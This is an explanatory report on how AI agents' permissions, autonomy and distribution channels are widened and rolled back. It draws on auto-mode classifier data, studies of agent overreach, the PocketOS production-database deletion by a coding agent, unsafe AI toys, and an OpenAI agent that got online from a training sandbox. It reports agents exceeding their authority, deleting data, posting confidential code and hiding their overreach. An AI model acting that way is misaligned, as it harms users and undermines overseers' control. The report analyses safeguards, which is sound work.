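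Wide permissions with approval fail in different ways from narrow permissions without it, even though the two can look equally cautious. Approval works only if the engineer pays attention to every approval request, while narrow permissions don't depend on the engineer's attention because software outside the model blocks the command. But some jobs, such as repairing the live database, need dangerous permissions, and for those the company has to rely on approval or a substitute for it.

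### A coding agent's ladder

Suppose a refund test starts failing overnight. At the lowest permission level, *report only*, the agent reads the code and reports that a rounding rule is wrong. The report may mislead the engineer, but nothing changes until the engineer acts. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) proposes evidence gates for coding agents and requires no evidence at this level.

With *previewed writes*, the agent prepares the exact change and displays it without applying it. GitHub's *Safe Rollout* calls this staged mode and recommends it when the main risk is poor judgement. A preview can't show whether the write would work, for instance whether two runs would collide or open the same ticket twice. To test that, GitHub recommends shadow evaluation, in which the agent writes to a disposable copy. GitHub sets no pass mark for moving up, but it advises teams to save each prediction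 when the agent makes it and to record whether a person or a program made any later correction.

With *approved writes*, the agent changes the real code once the engineer agrees. Khan and Kumar K S want the log at this stage to distinguish edits that succeeded from edits the agent only requested. They also want the engineer to see how often the agent hands back work that has not been checked since its last edit. They estimate that this happened in 23.4% of episodes in which an agent edited code, across 45 real sessions (95% interval 17% to 36%).

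With *unattended writes*, an agent edits without approval. Khan and Kumar K S would allow this only if each claim of finished work has passed an independent check or is flagged as not having passed one, and if no passwords or keys leak into the logs. For an agent that also merges and releases code by itself, they add a signed record of where each change came from, tests with known right answers, and automatic demotion if results get worse.

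On the last rung, *delegation*, the agent hands parts of the job to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, so a task the engineer never asked for looks authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before the first agent receives the results. Khan and Kumar K S require a record of which agent produced each version of each file. They also want at least 95% of an agent's claims of completed work to have independent support. In their own sessions, 42% of the items the agent ticked off after editing code had such support.

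All their data come from one developer using one product. Their software detects whether a check ran but not whether it passed, so the share of claims backed by a passing check may be below 42%. They also place delegation below unattended release, so the order of the top rungs isn't settled.

A company may also give a system less autonomy than it could handle. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems at ExxonMobil that operate one level below their assessed capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could carry out whole repairs unaided, but a person approves the consequential ones because a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other could act on engineers' requests about oil wells but only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. In both cases, the decision depended on how easily people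 could check and reverse the system's work, as well as on how good the work was.

An agent's permissions may also need to be reduced even if the agent itself hasn't changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent tested in calm markets. If the market becomes turbulent, those tests no longer support the same trading limits, and any order the agent queued under them should need fresh authorisation before it is sent. Shajari has tried this design only against a simulated broker.

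### Why Pegasus AI Studio stops at approval

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that lets scientists use coding agents to build and run large computations on shared machines. The service has three levels of autonomy. At "assist" the agent only proposes actions, at "approve" it acts but asks before higher-risk changes, and at "autopilot" it acts without asking. The default is "approve", and the developers have not moved any class of action to "autopilot".

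Permissions under the "approve" label vary by action. The agent reads logs and edits files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a write could alter the agent's own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting any computation to the shared machines, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

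Thareja and colleagues stop there because they lack evidence. The most natural action to allow unattended next is resubmitting a failed computation after a repair, but they first want evidence that the agent can do this reliably without human correction. The service therefore records each failure, including whether the user asked the agent for help and how the next run ended, and then asks the user whether the agent's suggestion worked. When they wrote the paper, they had no such feedback to evaluate. Most users so far had been the developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software, so even a good record would provide little evidence of how well the agent works for novices.

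By the rule of three, being 95% confident that fewer than one resubmission in 100 needs correction would require about 300 in a row that needed none. The count would also have to include the proposals that users rejected. If a user turns down ten bad resubmissions and approves 300 good ones, the approved runs look perfect, but an unattended agent would have carried out all 310. This is a good reason to follow GitHub's advice and save every prediction when the agent makes it.

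### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured what people allow agents to do in ordinary use. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from thousands of public API customers, but they couldn't join these calls into sessions, so Claude judged each one from its immediate context.

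At that time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had it approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee Claude, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

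This is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are also unusually heavy users, and some may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Interrupting also can't replace approval for every kind of action. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. An engineer who sees a 45-minute rewrite going wrong can stop it and restore the files, but a deletion that takes a second is over before anyone can interrupt it.

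In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Estimated involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest goals to 67% for the most complex.

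The 0.8% is a rate per call, and agents make many calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task with 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain products, so many tasks include none and some include dozens. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and code is unusually easy to test and restore. An agent that mainly sends refunds would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

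The study covers one company's models over a few months. Claude made the classifications, and it often couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether a customer's staff reviewed the result later. Tasks with many calls count for more in a sample of calls, so the percentages describe agents' activity, not the share of products that run without supervision.

### Claude Code's new default

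In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking most individual users to approve each action. It announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would use an automatic check instead from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had set otherwise. The check remained opt-in for Claude Enterprise and for people using Claude Code through the Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic planned to switch these customers within about a month, to give administrators time to review the change. On 22 October it announced the same default for most of its other apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations changed.

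In Claude Code's auto mode, actions that can't modify anything, such as reading a file, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. A classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't affect its decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

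Whether switching to auto mode gives an agent more autonomy depends on what the user did before. It does if the user had been approving each command. But a quarter of interactive sessions had been starting in a mode that bypasses all permission checks, and for those users auto mode adds a restraint.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people don't read the prompts. Users approved 97% of them, but that alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they look harder at some requests than at others.

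A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and partway through each session one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the totals Anthropic published:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
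|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers also became less attentive over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so 13.6% may underestimate the rate for an engineer guarding a live database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which probably helped the classifier. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

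Longer unattended runs could offset some of the reduction in dangerous commands. In this test, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier let through 11%, about an eighth as many. If auto mode led people to run agents for eight times as many actions, with the same share of them dangerous, about as many dangerous commands would get through as before. Anthropic reports that people who adopted auto mode on its business plans completed about 25% more code submissions, which suggests that actions increased by much less than eightfold, though submissions aren't a count of actions.

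Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the change than the test, because users chose their own mode and the share of flagged sessions with such harm doesn't show how often either mode leads to harm overall.

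The classifier's weak point is determining what the user has agreed to. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions that Claude had attempted at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

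Anthropic could have caught more of these actions by accepting more interruptions. The classifier's fast first stage missed only 6.6% of them but blocked 8.5% of ordinary tool calls. A slower second stage, which reviews whatever the first stage flags, cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

### When an agent does more than the user asked

An agent's permissions rarely match what its user meant to authorise. An agent may be able to delete every file in a folder when the user wanted only a list of them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents exceed their authorisation when no technical barrier stops them. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also posts confidential code on the forum from the user's account.

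The researchers started from 44 documented cases of this kind and expanded them into 286 tasks. They ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks for agents. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. Reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high).

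Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. That is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work, because they built the tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped. But they counted only the actions listed for each task, so they may have missed other oversteps. Each task also had a five-minute limit, so the results are weak evidence about agents that run for hours.

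In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious instructions such as prompt injection, so defences against attackers would not have solved the problem. Asking the user may help more. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The agents chose when to ask, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Even if asking caused the whole gap, agents that always asked would still overstep in about one run in seven.

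Stating what the user has authorised can also reduce overreach. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of harmless tasks without such a statement and 0.0% of the same tasks with one. A developer who writes careful limits into every test prompt may therefore see no overreach in testing, but the agent may still overstep after release, when users type only "fix the refund bug".

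However, agents don't reliably follow written rules over longer tasks. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange care on behalf of patients and gave them a guide explaining when they needed consent. Agents that read the guide still broke a permission rule in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that didn't.

Users could instead set rules that software enforces, but broad categories don't separate wanted actions from unwanted ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, of which 11 are needed for the day's goals and seven are overreach. Spending, sending and deleting each include actions of both kinds, so a rule that allows all spending permits some overreach, and a rule that forbids all spending blocks necessary work. A useful rule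 for the payments assistant would have to be narrower, such as "refund up to €50, only to the original card".

Reviewers also need more than the agent's own account of its work, such as logs that the agent can't edit. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and took some step to hide it. A catalogue can't show how common this is.

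### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, the agent was working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It used an API token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single call deleted both the data and the backups on that volume in nine seconds.

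The AI Incident Database dates the database deletion to Friday, 24 April, while 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) implies it happened the next day. Friday is more likely because another AI Incident Database entry places the deletion one day after a Railway product announcement on 23 April.

They also disagree about the damage. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the data was recovered within 30 minutes of their making contact on the Sunday. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that recovery took under an hour but left three months of data missing, from PocketOS's last external backup to the deletion. That gap would fit what the company lacked over the weekend, when it had only its own old backup and was rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails.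 Railway's separate disaster backups probably filled most or all of the gap. Even so, PocketOS was without its data for about two days, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't confirm that recovery was possible.

Crane emphasized the agent's written "confession", which listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the failures of the safeguards around it are easier to establish. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but they didn't stop the agent. The token allowed far more than a staging task needed. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions so that users could reverse them, but the agent used an older API route. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Railway's admission that deletion through this route had been immediate and irreversible.

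A token that worked only in the staging environment would have prevented the deletion whatever the model decided. Crane instead called for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. That might have worked, but Anthropic's testers approved most dangerous commands even early in a session, so such a prompt would need to be rare and hard to click through. Railway has since made the old route delay deletions as well. An agent whose token is too broad can still order the wrong deletion, but the customer now has time to cancel.

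## Integration channels: APIs, cloud resellers and partners' products

Four companies were involved in the PocketOS deletion, and none of them controlled the whole arrangement. Anthropic, for example, trained the model but did not control what a Railway token could delete. The channel people use to reach a model determines how many companies are between its developer and the user, and what each of them can see and stop.

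### One question by four routes

Suppose a five-year-old asks how to light a match, and the same model receives the question by four different routes.

In its own app, the developer writes the system prompt and manages the user's account, which it can restrict or close. It may also have an estimate of the user's age.

On the second route, a company builds a homework app and buys access to the model directly through the developer's API. The company now writes the system prompt, and only it knows who the pupil is. The pupil's question still passes through the developer's servers, where a classifier can scan it, but it arrives as text from a business customer. If the developer suspends the company, every other pupil loses the app too.

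The homework company could instead rent the model from a cloud reseller such as Amazon or Microsoft. The reseller then holds the contract and the billing details. Depending on the terms, the conversation may never reach the model's developer, which may have to ask the reseller to act against the app.

On the fourth route, the child asks a talking toy. The toymaker chose the toy's personality and filters, and a parent bought it from a retailer. The toymaker may have obtained the model through an API or a reseller.

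| Route | Who writes the instructions | Who knows the user | Who sees the conversation | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, for one user |
| Direct API | Homework company, within the developer's policies | Homework company | Both companies | Homework company for one user, developer for the whole app |
| Cloud reseller | Homework company | Homework company | Homework company, and the reseller or developer if the terms allow | Homework company or reseller, with the developer often acting through the reseller |
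| Partner's toy | Toymaker | The family, and the toymaker in part | Toymaker and perhaps its suppliers | Toymaker or its suppliers, while a retailer can only stop new sales |

A developer can see every conversation and still miss a problem. Suppose it handles 900,000 conversations a week from its own app, of which 0.1% fail, and a customer's toy adds 1,000 conversations, of which 2% fail. The overall failure rate rises from 0.100% to 0.102%. The toy's failure rate is twenty times the app's, but the developer would discover this only by calculating the rate for each customer separately.

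### The FoloToy teddy bear

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, and published the results that November in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*. They bought four toys and got three working well enough to test. One was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose other models on a website. It had no setting for the child's age.

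With GPT-4o, Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match. When testers asked about sex or drugs early in a conversation, it tended to give a little information and then change the subject. In conversations of ten minutes to an hour, again with GPT-4o, it became sexually explicit. After a tester mentioned "kink", Kumma described several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In another conversation, it introduced teacher-student and parent-child role play without being asked.

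The testers were adults who steered the conversations, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a child probably wouldn't ask the same questions. They present the replies as a sample, so the tests don't provide a failure rate. But a child may keep a toy for months and have long conversations with it, and OpenAI had already acknowledged that its safeguards could be less reliable in such conversations.

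Grok, a stuffed rocket made by Curio, did much better in the tests, although it also appears to have used an OpenAI model. Curio lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's data. With the user's age set to five, Grok refused most questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits in long conversations. Miko 3, a small robot whose underlying model is unclear, retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next, which made it hard to lead gradually towards a forbidden subject. This is not a controlled comparison, because Curio doesn't disclose which model it uses. Still, it suggests that a partner's instructions, filters and memory settings can change p(s) a great deal. A developer that tested only the bare model couldn't have predicted how either toy would behave.

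OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy took all its products off sale and announced a safety audit. By late November the bear was back on sale, after what the company described as a full week of review.

It is unclear which model the bear used by then. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Gizmodo found the site still advertising GPT-4o. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found that owners could select two versions of the newer GPT-5.1. That headline overstated the evidence, since neither OpenAI nor FoloToy had confirmed that OpenAI had lifted the suspension.

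In March 2026, FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. Landymore considers several explanations in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. The claim may have been false, or FoloToy may have opened a new account under another name. It may also have been using one of OpenAI's models with downloadable weights, which OpenAI can't switch off. OpenAI didn't give enough detail to settle the question.

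A suspension also stops only one supplier's model. Kumma's owners could already pick a different model, and the instructions for lighting a match had come from Mistral's model.

The bear, Kumma, had improved when PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. It cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The improvement could have come from a newer model, FoloToy's own filters or both. A talking bunny from another company, Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a rigorous review after the first tests.

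### Widening without the developer's decision

OpenAI told PIRG in 2025 that nobody under 13 was permitted to use any of its models. It had never released a chatbot for three-year-olds, but toymakers released such chatbots anyway. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that age limits covered people using a developer's own chatbot but often not companies building on the model, which made this easier. PIRG found more than two dozen toys advertised as running on leading models, though some of the advertisements may be false.

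Partners can widen the geography in the same way. Mortimer (2026) found at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing (*UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*). A model developer that prepared carefully for Britain would have tested its own app there, probably without knowing these toys existed.

The hardware adds features too. Daily Voice reports that a robotic pet called Ropet unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a mode that its maker claims prevents new photos. Testing the language model would not reveal a fault in the toy's camera.

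Sometimes the partner is unknown. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with advice for someone in a self-harm crisis. Nobody could find out who made it. A model developer can't suspend a customer it can't identify, and parents can complain only to the shop.

Retailers may therefore be better placed to act than the model's developer, because they know which toys they sell, even though they don't see the conversations. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Ulanoff (2026) reports in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* that by 3 December Amazon was removing many AI toys and introducing stricter safety checks. These checks could stop unsafe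 toys from being sold, but they don't address the toys children already have.

### Resold and indirect access

After the first tests of Alilo's bunny, OpenAI said that it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain (Harding, 2025, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). The bunny could still have been using an OpenAI model. Alilo could have hired another company to run the software or bought access through an intermediary, and either would have hidden Alilo's name from OpenAI.

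An intermediary can pass on some information about users. Vercel runs a gateway that gives software companies access to models from several developers. Its documentation describes a *safety identifier*, a code of up to 64 characters that stands for one end user. The software company attaches the code to each request. The code might be a random number or a scrambled version (a hash) of an internal user ID. If the user hasn't signed in, the company can send a code for the session instead.

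The identifier helps the model's developer only if each company along the route passes it on. Even then, the developer can tell only that two requests with the same identifier probably came from the same account, not that the user is five or that a whole family shares the toy.

Channels can also receive the same change at different times. Cloud customers were due to get Claude Code's auto mode about a month after individual subscribers, so results from subscribers in late August 2026 reflected a different level of autonomy from the one most cloud customers had. Channels also differ in how much researchers can see. Anthropic's researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but not on the API.

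### Controls on API customers

An AI company can ask what a customer is building before granting access. For its March 2026 study, PIRG signed up as a developer with several AI companies. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions and required little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. The testers built a simulated AI teddy bear on three platforms, in under 15 minutes each. According to NBC News, one of those platforms was Anthropic's, so its questions evidently didn't stop them.

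It would still be worth asking customers whether they are making a product for children. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG study, suggests that a developer should at least have a list of those who say they are. The developer could then test those products first and monitor their traffic separately. A customer could lie, but many small toymakers probably wouldn't think they had anything to hide.

Usage policies govern what customers may do once they have access. OpenAI requires its customers to keep minors safe and not to expose them to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content. Google forbids the use of its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys that claimed to use Gemini. A policy gives the developer grounds to suspend a customer, but someone has to discover the violation first. OpenAI runs classifiers on API traffic to find violations. It also offers detection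 tools to customers, though Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toymakers had to use them.

Customer verification would make a suspension harder to evade. If a developer checks a company's registration and the identity of a responsible person, the company can't return as easily with a new email address.

Rate limits restrict how many requests a customer can send in a given time. They control N without improving p(s). If a new customer can hold at most 1,000 conversations a day and 2% fail, there will be at most about 20 failures a day until the developer raises the limit. Raising the limit can serve as an evidence gate if someone examines the product first. A customer with ten accounts could get around the limit, so rate limits also depend on verification.

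Safety identifiers make enforcement more precise. Suppose one of the homework app's 50,000 pupils repeatedly asks for help with a dangerous weapon. Without identifiers, the model developer must suspend the whole app or rely on the homework company to find the pupil. With them, the model developer can block only that pupil, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. The homework company can also route OpenAI's warnings and deactivation notices to the staff who investigate such cases. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends identifiers for products with individual users but doesn't require them.

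Developers similarly leave some child-safety measures to partners. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* suggests that customers ready to do more block search terms linked to child sexual abuse material. Careful companies will probably follow this advice, but the developer has more reason to worry about companies that don't read it.

Contractual audit rights would let a developer inspect a partner's logs, filters and test results. Inspections could reveal problems that a scan of individual messages misses, such as a toy with no age setting. But they are expensive, and a developer with many thousands of API customers could audit only a few. Products for children and products that can move money would be sensible places to start.

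### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the company that supplies a general-purpose model and the company that builds something with it. It uses *provider* for whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A product can therefore have one provider for the model and another for the finished system.

A model's provider must give builders enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties. The documentation must include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the usage policy, the technical means of integration, and, where applicable, information about the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

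A toymaker couldn't learn from the documentation how often its bear will discuss matches with a five-year-old, because the model's provider doesn't know. The Act also imposes no general duty on builders to send their results back to the model's provider. The provider of a high-risk system must monitor it after release and report serious incidents to the authorities, but the company that trained the underlying model may learn of them only later.

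A company that builds a chatbot and sells it under its own name is the chatbot's provider from the start. If the system is high-risk, the provider has heavier duties, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Another company can take over these duties by putting its name on an existing high-risk system, by substantially modifying one, or by changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if the payments company's shopping partner began using the assistant to decide which customers could get credit, the partner would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The payments company would then have to supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

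European Commission guidelines treat a builder that modifies a model as the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Writing a system prompt uses no training computation, and ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) usually uses far less than a third. A toymaker could therefore change a model's behaviour considerably without taking on a model provider's duties.

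The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties, and the rule that people must know they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 to comply |
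| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws |

AI toys could come under the last of these rules if toy-safety law requires an outside body to assess them. Until then, families in the EU rely mainly on existing product-safety and data-protection law, and on whatever suppliers and shops enforce.

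### Local knowledge and thinner evidence

Partners can make a model safer as well as riskier. The shopping app that carries the payments assistant has records of what a customer ordered and whether the parcel arrived, so it can catch a false refund claim that the payments company would have paid. A Polish retailer would also have staff who can read complaints in Polish and know the local consumer law. Partners with narrow products can block subjects that a general chatbot has to handle. The maker of a toy, for example, can block discussion of knives because the toy has little need for it.

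But the payments company learns less about how its assistant performs in the partner's app. Suppose the partner forwards only complaints, and customers complain about one failure in twenty. If 1,000 conversations produce no complaints, they provide about as much evidence as 50 fully checked ones. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6% on the failure rate, compared with 0.3% if someone had checked all 1,000.

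A random sample would help much more. If the partner shared 300 conversations chosen at random and careful graders found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%. Customers would need to know about this use of their messages, and the partner would have to remove personal details first. The partner should draw a fresh sample whenever it changes its instructions or filters, since the old one would come from a different product.

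Developers can also test a finished product without access to the partner's data. PIRG's four toys cost $494 in total, which is little for a company that supplies the models inside them. But developers can test only the products they know about, which is a good reason to ask customers what they are building and to make resellers pass on the answers.

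## Which expansion steps can be reversed, and what happened when companies tried

A developer that finds a serious problem after widening an envelope will usually want to return to the earlier one. Engineers call this a *rollback*. Suppose the payments company discovers that its assistant has been refunding the wrong customers. It can stop further refunds the same day by removing the assistant's refund tool, but this won't recover the money already paid out.

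Four measurements describe how reversible a step is. The *time to detect* runs from the first harm until someone who can act knows about it. The *time to withdraw* runs from then until the step is no longer in force, including time spent deciding what to do. *Persisting harm* is harm that continues after the withdrawal. The fourth measurement is how much people who have come to depend on the step lose when it is withdrawn.

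A rough formula combines the first three:

**harm from a bad step = harm rate × (detection time + withdrawal time) + what persists**

The harm rate is the extra expected harm per day or week that the step causes. In the earlier example, letting the payments assistant settle disputes without review raised expected harm from €416,000 to about €2 million a week, or €1.6 million extra. If the company took two weeks to notice, the delay would cost €3.2 million. Taking an hour to restore the review would add about €9,500, so cutting that hour to a few seconds would save little. Noticing in two days instead of two weeks would save about €2.7 million.

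The last term should leave out harm already counted in the harm rate, such as a wrong refund that the company never recovers. But if the assistant wrongly reported a customer for fraud, lenders might keep refusing that customer credit for months after the company fixed the assistant, and the last term should include those refusals.

The formula assumes a steady harm rate, which is unrealistic when a harmful use spreads from person to person. It also leaves out the harm that withdrawing a step does to people who depend on it. If that harm is great enough, repairing the step in place may do less harm than withdrawing it.

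Some reversals are fast and nearly complete. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that reached part of the company's infrastructure at 2:10 p.m. on 9 July 2025. OpenAI rolled it back, and the incident was over by 3:05 p.m. One model's API had degraded service for about 20 minutes, and ChatGPT's search function had more errors for about 35. Little harm would have persisted, because people can usually repeat failed requests, which are quicker to detect than wrong answers that look right.

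### Revoking a permission and undoing an action

The entries below are rough judgements about a typical step on each axis.

| Axis | Time to detect | Time to withdraw | What persists | Cost to people who depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic volume | Short for common failures, long for rare ones | Minutes, with a cap on requests | The results of failures nobody corrected | Some people wait or lose access |
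| User population | Long if the harm happens away from the screen | Hours for a type of account, longer if the developer must first identify the users | Injuries, and habits people formed | Loss of help or company, perhaps in a crisis |
| Geography | Up to a year for seasonal hazards | Minutes to hours | Injuries and legal liability | Residents lose the service |
| Feature set | Short if logs record tool use, long for leaks | Minutes to switch off a tool | Leaked data, published images and stored notes | Users must change their routines |
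| Autonomy and permissions | Seconds to months | Seconds to revoke a credential or restore approval | Payments, deletions and messages | Staff must take back work they no longer have time for |
| Integration channel | Long if partners forward only complaints | Minutes to cut off a partner, months with fair notice, never for published weights | Copies and devices outside the developer's control | The partner's customers may lose the whole product |

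Withdrawing a step is easier than repairing its effects, and the difference is largest for autonomy and permissions. A developer can prevent future actions by revoking a permission in its own software, but undoing a past action often requires someone else's help. An engineer can restore a file from a saved version, but recovering a payment may require the recipient's bank to cooperate, and an email can't be taken back once a stranger has read it.

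An action may also be reversible only for a limited time. Suppose the payments company can recover 90% of wrong refunds within an hour but only 30% after a day. If it detects mistakes after two days, the 90% figure is irrelevant. Before letting the assistant issue refunds unattended, the company should compare how long it takes to find a mistake with how long it has to undo one. Delaying each payment by a day would help if somebody checked it during that day.

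### What a 35-second halt does not undo

In November 2026, OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs, one of its safeguards from training to deployment. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure, including agents that generate material for training and evaluation. It can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it is designed to stop model output if it fails.

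The announcement followed an incident in September, when an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. That duration is not directly comparable to the 35 seconds, which are counted from when somebody decides to stop a job and so exclude the time a monitor takes to raise an alert and people take to judge it. An agent could still run for hours before a 35-second halt began.

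A halt also doesn't undo anything the agent has already done. It cannot retrieve data the agent sent to an outside server or restore a file the agent deleted. A program the agent started on another machine may keep running after the model stops. For actions as fast as the nine-second PocketOS deletion, a block or an enforced delay is more useful than a quick stop.

### Waymo's freeway service

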